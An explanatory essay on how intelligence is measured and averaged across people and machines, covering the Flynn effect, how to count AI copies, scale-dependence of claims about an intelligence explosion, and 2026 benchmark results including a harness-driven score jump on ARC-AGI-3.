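A rise in average IQ appears only if tests are scored against old norms. Psychologists call the twentieth-century rise of about three points a decade the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The first Wechsler test for children came out in 1949, and its publisher didn't revise it until 1974. At three points a decade, the average American child would by then have scored about 107 on the old edition but 100 on the new one.

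The change of norms also shows up in individual children's records. According to *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance*, pupils in special education gained very slightly when they retook the same edition of the Wechsler test, but their scores fell sharply when they took a newer one.

Researchers can measure the Flynn effect by comparing people's scores on old and new editions of an IQ test, or by giving one edition to children born in different years. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) used both methods with data from 1,187 children in and around Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive editions between 1957 and 1999. General ability rose by 3.1 IQ points per decade of birth, and the two changes of edition together lowered scores by about 11 points.

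The rise in IQ scores may now be slowing in the United States. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compared the scores of 186 people who took both the WAIS-IV and the WAIS-5, about four weeks apart on average, and the results implied a gain of only 1.2 points a decade. A comparison of the WAIS-5 with the children's test, in 98 sixteen-year-olds, gave the same figure. Both samples are small, and neither includes younger children.

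The rate matters in American courts because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with an intellectual disability. A widely used guideline subtracts 0.3 points from an IQ score for every year since the publisher collected the norms. For someone who took the WAIS-IV in 2024, the correction is about five points, which would lower a score of 73 to 68. At the newer rate, it would be only about two points.

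### Whether people became more intelligent

Dutch conscripts gained 21 IQ points between 1952 and 1982, so the average conscript of 1952 would have scored 79 on the 1982 norms. It's hard to believe that half of that generation was close to having an intellectual disability. Flynn writes in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that either today's children are far brighter than their parents or IQ tests are, at least sometimes, poor measures of intelligence.

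James Flynn attributed much of the rise in IQ scores to a growing habit of abstract thinking. If you ask people today what a dog and a rabbit have in common, they will probably say that both are mammals. Someone a century ago might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The second answer is sensible, but an IQ test gives more credit for the first.

Some psychologists call the gains "hollow" because scores didn't rise the most on the subtests most closely related to the general factor. In the Louisville data, scores on eight of 11 subtests rose by more or by less than their loadings on that factor predict, though the deviations were small to moderate. Scores for copying symbols rose by about five IQ points a decade, while vocabulary showed no clear change. Giangrande and colleagues still reject the word "hollow" because the harm that iodine deficiency does to a child's abilities doesn't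 follow the general factor exactly either, and nobody dismisses that harm. Their argument is a good reason to take the gains seriously, but it better supports the claim that several abilities improved by different amounts than the claim that one quantity called intelligence went up.

The general factor may also be getting weaker as people specialize. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,392 Austrians tested between 2005 and 2018. Scores rose on every part of the test, while the share of variation explained by a single factor fell from 90.8 to 89.2 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Even a clear drop would mean only that the correlations between tests had weakened, not that average ability had changed.

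Scores can also change because the questions age. Andrzejewski and colleagues mention a reported decline in French adults' scores between 1999 and 2009. The decline came from questions that worked differently in the two groups, not from a loss of ability.

### One machine, a million copies, eight billion copies

Old norms alone wouldn't be enough for a graph that includes machines, because the WAIS-5 stops at 160. If eight billion machines with the highest possible score joined eight billion people, the mean would be 130, and no improvement in the machines could raise it further. Bostrom's IQ of 6,455 removes the ceiling. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that a machine could have this score. With n machines and eight billion people who average 100, the mean is

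(8 billion × 100 + n × 6,455) / (8 billion + n).

The first machine is 6,355 IQ points above the average person. Adding it to a population of eight billion people would raise the average by less than a millionth of a point.

| Machines scoring 6,455 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0000008 | 100 |
| 1 million | 100.8 | 100.002 |
| 1 billion | 806 | 102 |
| 4 billion | 2,218 | 110 |
| 7 billion | 3,066 | 123 |
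| 8 billion | 3,278 | between about 195 and 6,455 |
| 9 billion | 3,464 | 6,455 |

The median is the score in the middle of the ranking. Every two machines added at the top move the middle up by one person, so even with seven billion machines the median is still the score of a fairly bright human. With exactly eight billion machines, the two middle scores are those of the most able person, at about 195, and a machine, and adding one more machine makes the median a machine's score, 6,455.

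With a billion machines, the mean is 806, although no person or machine scores near that. The median is 102, and some people have that score, but it doesn't show that a billion machines score far above every human.

The mean would barely change when the first superintelligence arrived. It would rise sharply later, when someone made a billion copies, even if none of them could do anything the first machine couldn't.

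### Which machines to count

The table assumes that every copy is an individual. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up a customer's home internet. They ask whether this is one agent, because the copies start out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own tasks and memory. They raise the question because a court can't penalize an AI for breaking the law without knowing which AI did it. They propose special corporations, owned by people and run by AIs, as the units the law deals with, so a corporation run by a million copies would count as one.

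*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers has considered for the mind in an AI conversation. One is the trained model, but a model is abstract, like a recipe, and doesn't have to be running anywhere. Another is the hardware, but a single conversation can move between computers, and one computer can handle many conversations. A third is the model as it runs in one conversation, but a company can switch models halfway through. Chalmers therefore proposes the "thread", the whole chain of running models that handle the same conversation in turn.

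*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), a paper on the moral status of AI, treats each running instance as a separate subject, though it allows that instances that share information might form a larger whole. If only running instances count, the world's average intelligence would rise and fall with the number of customers using AI.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) mostly counts roles. If one model on one group of chips provided a hundred people with "virtual friends", he would count a hundred digital minds. On this basis, he expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He defines these minds by traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, so they needn't be superintelligent. But if 500 million of them did score 6,455, the mean for people and machines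 together would be 474. If all 500 million ran on the same five models and we counted models instead, the mean would be 100.000004.

As Shiller notes, we could also avoid the question of who is an individual by counting computations, but then there would be no average per individual.

Whichever way we count, the mean doesn't measure what people and machines can do together. In *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, Halmes (2013) treats a group's intelligence as a separate quantity and asks whether it can exceed that of the group's best member. Suppose three programs each answer 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. A majority vote will be right 78 percent of the time if they make their mistakes independently, but only 70 percent if they are identical copies that always agree. The mean of their individual scores is 70 percent in both cases.

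### When people get worse and machines get better

Even if everyone agreed on whom to count, the mean would be meaningful only if each IQ point marked an equal difference in intelligence. If a person and a machine both score 100, and later the person scores 60 and the machine 130, their average falls from 100 to 95. But if IQ is only an ordinal scale, we could relabel the 130 as 200, since the scores would stay in the same order. The same performances would then raise the average from 100 to 130.

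This can't happen with the rescalings that an interval scale allows. If we double every score and add 10, the two start at 210 and end at 130 and 270, so their average still falls, from 210 to 200.

A similar problem has already come up with people. Winter and colleagues cite a 2019 study of more than 10,000 adolescents, in which scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 points among those below 70. We can't say whether the gain at the top was larger than the loss at the bottom unless a point represents the same difference in intelligence at both ends of the scale.

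People's skills could decline everywhere while machines improve. There is some evidence of a decline, at least in one country and one skill. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that students' reasoning with figures fell by about five IQ points over the decade, on a test that worked the same way throughout. AI chatbots can't explain the part of the decline that occurred between 2012 and 2018, because they weren't yet in common use.

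If all eight billion people lost five IQ points each, a total of 40 billion, a million machines would each have to gain 40,000 points to keep the combined average the same. No test could show whether a machine had gained 40,000 points or 400, so whoever assigns the machines' scores also decides whether the average rises or falls.

The direction of the change in the mean is more reliable if nobody gets worse. When machines better than every human join the population and people stay as they are, the mean rises under any relabelling that keeps the order, but the size of the rise is still arbitrary. The rescaling rule used earlier for Hsu's projections hardly changes ordinary IQs, but it turns an IQ of 6,455 into just under 300. Adding eight billion copies of a machine with that score then brings the mean to about 200 instead of 3,278, and adding a million copies raises it by only 0.025 points.

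### Summaries that need only an order

Some summaries don't depend on the size of the steps between scores. Suppose three people score 90, 100 and 110, and two machines score 95 and 105. Later the people score 60, 70 and 80, and the machines score 120 and 130. The last column relabels the machines' new scores as 180 and 200.

| | Before | After | After, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 92 | 118 |
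| Median | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Highest score | 110 | 130 | 200 |
| Share above 110 | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The median falls, while the highest score and the share above 110 rise, whichever labels we use. For the median and the highest score, only the direction of the change is meaningful. We can't say that the highest score rose by 20 points, because it rises by 90 in the last column. The share above 110 is a real percentage, and we can state it without using IQ, for example as the share of minds that can solve a particular problem.

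When there is an even number of minds, the usual rule for the median is to average the two middle scores. In the example with eight billion machines, this would give about 3,325, halfway between the scores of the most able person and a machine. But "halfway" has no meaning on an ordinal scale, so we can report only the two middle scores.

Making a billion copies of the best machine would change the median and the share above a fixed level, but not the highest score. All three summaries still require ranking people and machines in a single order. We can do that if the machines do better than people on every task, but we may not be able to if their strengths are uneven.

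None of the three would show by itself whether people are losing skills. To measure that, we would leave the machines out and keep scoring people against the old norms.

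## When a rise in measured intelligence is a discontinuity

A plot of measured intelligence over time would probably turn sharply upward if a superintelligence appeared. Many people would call that a discontinuity, but any of four events could produce it. Intelligence may have jumped from one level to another with no system in between. It may have passed through every level in between very quickly. It may be growing without limit as some date approaches. Or the test may have stopped working, for example because its makers changed the norms.

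True jumps are hard to recognize in AI because the best score so far changes only when a new model is released. On a graph, even a tiny improvement looks like a jump. People therefore usually use "discontinuity" more loosely, to mean a rise far larger than the earlier trend predicts. But the trend depends on the scale used. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the difficulty of measuring intelligence among the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections to an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines.

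### What a change of scale does

Suppose the best score is 100 until the end of 2029 and 200 from then on, with no system scoring in between. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the scores are 2 and about 2.3, so the gap is smaller but occurs on the same date. Every continuous rescaling that keeps the order of the scores leaves a gap, because two different scores can't become the same score, but the gap can be any size above zero.

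Whether a rise in scores is steep or accelerating depends on the scale. A score that doubles every year goes from 1 to 1,024 in ten years, but its base-2 logarithm rises in a straight line from 0 to 10. The reverse rescaling turns a straight line into an exponential curve. However, no continuous rescaling can turn a continuous rise into a jump.

Even growth to infinity can disappear. The curve x = 1/(T − t) becomes infinite at time T. Here are its values for T = 10 years, along with the rescaled score 1 − 1/x:

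| Year t | x = 1/(10 − t) | 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 9.99 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Approaching 10 | Without limit | Towards 1 |

Since 1/x is 10 − t, the rescaled score is t − 9, a straight line that rises by one every year. Both columns describe the same machines, which pass every finite value of x before year 10. If each value stands for a harder problem, the machines will have solved all those problems by then, whichever scale is used.

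*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses the same rescaling in reverse. Suppose perfect chess counts as 1 and the best program's skill at time t is t, so it rises steadily toward 1. If we measure skill as 1/(1 − t) instead, it goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany it. He prefers the original scale because a program with 0.001 more skill seems only a tiny bit more intelligent, even near perfect play.

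Rescaling can't repair a broken series. If two systems both get every question right, their scores will be equal on any scale. Converting scores to log-odds can even make ability seem to grow without limit when the test has become too easy, because a score of 100 percent becomes infinite. New norms also break a series, and researchers can connect its two parts only by giving both versions of the test to the same people, as with the WAIS-IV and the WAIS-5.

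### Chalmers on choosing a measure

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument for an intelligence explosion. He calls a machine AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If every AI+ machine can create one more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount, enough generations will lead to AI++.

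He admits that the argument depends on the measure. If it works on one measure, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Suppose each generation scores ten times as high as the last:

| Generation | Original score x | Logarithm of x | 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 |

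The same four machines seem to explode, improve steadily or level off.

Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions well enough that we would ordinarily call a system far above human if it scored far above human level. One could also define δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, as long as we would call a system at that multiple superintelligent.

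Intuition rules out some measures. Few people would accept one that puts generation 3 barely above generation 2 if generation 3 can do far more. But intuition may not be enough to choose between the original score and its logarithm. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter both had plenty of experience with people, yet they disagreed about how far Einstein is from the village idiot.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replies in *The Singularity: A Reply* that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on it would matter. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the Flynn effect and cultural progress would also lead to superintelligence eventually. Chalmers replies that the Flynn effect, at three IQ points a decade, would add only 90 points in 300 years, whereas he is arguing for superintelligence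 within centuries.

### A capacity that improves itself

Some people doubt that intelligence is one thing, so Chalmers restates the argument without assuming that it is. He uses a capacity G that helps a system create others with more of G, and a capacity H that we care about and rises with G. For example, G could be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and nothing stops the process, G will explode and H will rise with it. A war or a lack of interest in building the next system could stop it.

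His condition on G is that if one system has k times as much G as another, it can create a system with at least k times as much G as the other could create. Suppose people create a machine with 1.1 times their own G. That machine can then create one with at least 1.1 times its own G, and if this continues, G exceeds 100 times the human level within 49 generations, because 1.1 to the power of 49 is about 107.

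Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious problem of this kind. If the first generation's intelligence rises by 10 percent and each later generation's percentage gain is half the one before, all the generations together add only about 21 percent.

The link between G and H can be much looser. It is enough that for every level of H, however high, some level of G guarantees it. This condition compares levels and doesn't involve multiples.

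Chalmers's argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence, but it still needs a suitable scale for G. Its condition is that an increase in G brings a proportionate increase in the G of the systems that can be created, and whether this holds depends on the scale. If two systems with a G of 100 and 1,000 can create successors with a G of 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, the ratio is ten in both pairs and the condition holds. On a logarithmic scale, the creators have a G of 2 and 3 and the successors 3 and 4. The ratio is then 1.5 for the creators but only 1.33 for the successors, so the condition fails, although the same systems can create the same successors.

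The restatement is still useful because it directs attention to the capacities people want to know about. Chalmers mentions doing science, creating weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. Programming ability could explode without every one of these rising. He thinks scientific ability is more likely than happiness to rise with it, though better designers might be able to create happier systems.

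### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence makes sense for machines, but he doubts that it will grow fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity.

Growth of 2 percent a year is exponential, but at that rate a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even with a doubling every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates of a discontinuity therefore assume growth like that of 1/(T − t), which approaches infinity as t approaches T. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

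Curves like this can fit past data well and still make wrong predictions. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

He also thinks good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold. This too depends on the scale, because each researcher achieved far more in 2014 than in 1971 if we count the transistors added instead of the doublings.

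His argument from bottlenecks doesn't have this problem, because it is about how long things take. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the process becomes at most ten times faster. Building factories and generating power could slow self-improvement in this way, whatever scale we use for the machines' intelligence. Physical limits, such as the size of atoms, could also stop it.

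Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and he asks what that could mean. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

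In 2024 he wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of performance that consistently grew exponentially. METR's time horizon, which grew about 90-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, is now a candidate. But the same progress can be described as linear if it is measured by the logarithm of the time horizon.

Chalmers supported his claim about proportional gains with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that a small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when easy improvements were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing machines, and that the difference in design ability may not have been small. We can't check how large it was because we have no scale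 for design ability.

### Linear and exponential progress in chess

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten doubts that anything will literally become infinite, because virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. In a second post for the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he argues that even exponential growth in machine intelligence isn't assured. Computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year for decades, but the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years.

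Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. The rate of improvement might then depend on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. The table compares this with two other assumptions:

| Rate of improvement is proportional to | Rate at level 100 compared with level 10 | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of intelligence | 2 times | Barely faster than linear |
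| Intelligence | 10 times | Exponential |
| Intelligence squared | 100 times | Infinite in finite time |

Readers objected that Elo is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so at roughly the historical rate of 50 points a year, a player's odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 33 percent a year.

Felten's response, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), accepts that a rating called ExpElo, which uses ratios instead of differences, makes exactly the same predictions as Elo. But he considers Elo more natural, because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 points wide. These conventions show that chess players find equal Elo steps convenient, but not that the steps are equal increases in intelligence.

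Comparisons of growth rates also depend on the choice of scale. The odds improved by 33 percent a year and computing power by 60 percent, so the result grew more slowly than the input. But the square of the odds predicts games equally well, and it grew by 78 percent a year, faster than computing power. With either measure, a program should take about 61 percent of the points against one that is 18 months older, and computing power doubles in that time.

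One reader, Sami Liedes, wrote that we can only rank chess players and that any number beyond the ranking is arbitrary. Felten replied that this is arguably right for chess, but that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of pictures a program gets wrong. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* discusses such error rates. They measure something real, but they don't determine how fast progress is. A fall from 10 to 1 percent prevents ten times as many errors as a fall from 1 to 0.1 percent, but both make errors ten times rarer.

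Felten also expected chess ratings to level off within a few years because programs were approaching perfect play. Suppose a program makes one mistake in every 100 moves and plays 50 moves per game. About half its games contain no mistake, so it should score at least 25 percent against a perfect player, which puts it at most about 200 rating points below perfection. If ratings flatten because no better chess is possible, the measure is still working.

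### Whether anyone would notice an explosion

Time can also be measured on different scales. Hutter and Chalmers quote a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, faster computers let them do two years of research in less calendar time.

| Calendar years | Years the programs experience | Computing speed |
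|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 8 | 16 |

In calendar time, the speed becomes infinite at year four. In the programs' own time, it doubles every two years forever.

Hutter imagines programs living in a simulated world. If faster hardware speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, the programs notice only that the outside world is slowing down. People outside see the simulated world speed up until they can no longer follow it. Efficiently compressed data also looks like random noise, so outside observers might not be able to tell that anything intelligent is happening. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from both inside and outside.

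Chalmers is more optimistic. He expects the programs to have some processes that haven't sped up, which they could use for comparison, and he thinks they could notice the differences that better algorithms make. He also expects people outside to see effects on their own world, though he agrees that they probably couldn't observe the whole process. His reply is convincing for any machine that acts outside its simulation, because we could measure its output in our own time, such as the number of medicines it designs each year.

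Universal intelligence, the measure Hutter developed with Legg, can't exceed 1, so scores can't grow explosively. On a graph, a tiny lead near that limit could look unimportant, but Hutter also shows that it might still decide which machine gains power, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

### Counting years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by the number of years that progress at the previous rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. In one record of computer chess ratings, for instance, it finds a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a little over five years of earlier progress.

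This makes it possible to compare chess with ships or explosives, but extending the earlier trend still requires a scale. Suppose a score is 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years and 64 in the fifth. If the score had kept doubling, it would have reached 64 two years later than it did. If it had kept rising by four points a year, as it did between the third and fourth years, it would have reached 64 13 years later. AI Impacts says it uses judgement to extend trends. Once people agree on the expected curve, though, rescaling it together with the scores doesn't change the number of years.

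AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a moderate discontinuity as one worth 10 to 100 years of progress and a large one as worth at least 100. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty had at least one moderate or large discontinuity, and 15 had a large one. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, caused one of the largest, worth about 2,000 years of progress in sending a message across the ocean. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counts ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

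The researchers looked for cases that people already suspected of being discontinuous, so these numbers don't show that half of all technologies jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies, finds 12 with a big discontinuity and assumes that a third of those would survive closer study. That gives four in 50, which may still be too high.

AI Impacts sees no convincing reason to expect a large discontinuity from human-level AI, but considers the question open. It excludes measures that start at zero, such as the number of superintelligences, because a jump from zero to one can't be compared with earlier progress. If machines improve themselves a little faster each time, there isn't strictly a discontinuity, although it might look like one to us.

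It also rejects the argument that a company could cause a discontinuity by quickly making many copies of a new AI. Companies can copy almost any program cheaply, but the new version usually replaces many copies of a slightly worse one. A billion copies of the first superintelligence would raise the world's average intelligence much less if a billion copies of a nearly equal machine were already running.

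A smooth improvement can have sudden consequences. Boats may get better gradually until one day a boat reaches the next island. Unlike the rescalings above, a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a boat can reach the island, can turn a continuous rise into a jump. AI Impacts expects such jumps to be small in value for money. If a gun were suddenly 100 times as useful above a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would spend up to nearly 100 times as much to reach that speed, and the gun would cost more too. AI Impacts acknowledges that this argument is theoretical.

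### A sharp rise and a steady one in 2026

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gives AI models unfamiliar games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model has to explore, predict what its actions will do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published the following results in 2026:

| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
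|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The rate of progress more than tripled when measured in percentage points, from about 7 a month before July to 24 afterwards, but barely changed when measured in log-odds, from about 1.1 to 1.0.

The years-of-progress test doesn't work well here, because the benchmark came out in March and had no earlier trend. If we use March to July as the trend, Astra's score arrived about three months early when measured in percentages and roughly on time when measured in log-odds. Both results are far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

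Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) explains that this OpenAI-specific harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The programmer Simon Willison notes that using this harness was also cheaper, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. A graph that rose from 0.5 to 99.9 percent would combine the effects of better models and a change in the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls the rise to 62.7 percent enormous and says it is the one the benchmark supports.

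OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* itself says that, with 99.9 percent, the model has reached the limit of what the benchmark can measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no comparable surge. Over the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 or 15 for the recent trend. Astra was therefore less than two months ahead of the trend.

Both results can be right. In Epoch's formula, a model's percentage on a benchmark changes little while the benchmark is far too hard, rises quickly once the model can solve some of it, and levels off near 100. If half a year of ordinary progress adds 7 points to the index, and each point adds 0.8 to the log-odds on some benchmark, the log-odds rise by 5.6, enough to take a score from 0.5 to 58 percent. The 0.8 is made up, so this example doesn't explain what happened on ARC-AGI-3. Developers may also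 have made unusual progress on exactly the abilities it tests.

### Statements that don't depend on the scale

Here are some claims that people could make about these scores:

| Statement | After a rescaling that keeps the order |
|---|---|
| Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5 | Still true |
| The best score passed Claude Opus 5's level by 3 September | Still true |
| Astra's score was about twice that of Claude Opus 5 | Can become false |
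| Scores rose faster after July than before | Can become false |
| Scores are growing exponentially | Can become false |

We can also describe what machines do without an ability scale, in terms that stay true however we number the scores. For example, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels.

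Counts of real-world results can also reveal a discontinuity, even if nobody knows the machines' IQ. Suppose researchers had been finding cures for two diseases a year, and machines then found cures for 50 in one year. At the old rate, the 48 extra cures would have taken another 24 years, which would make this a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.
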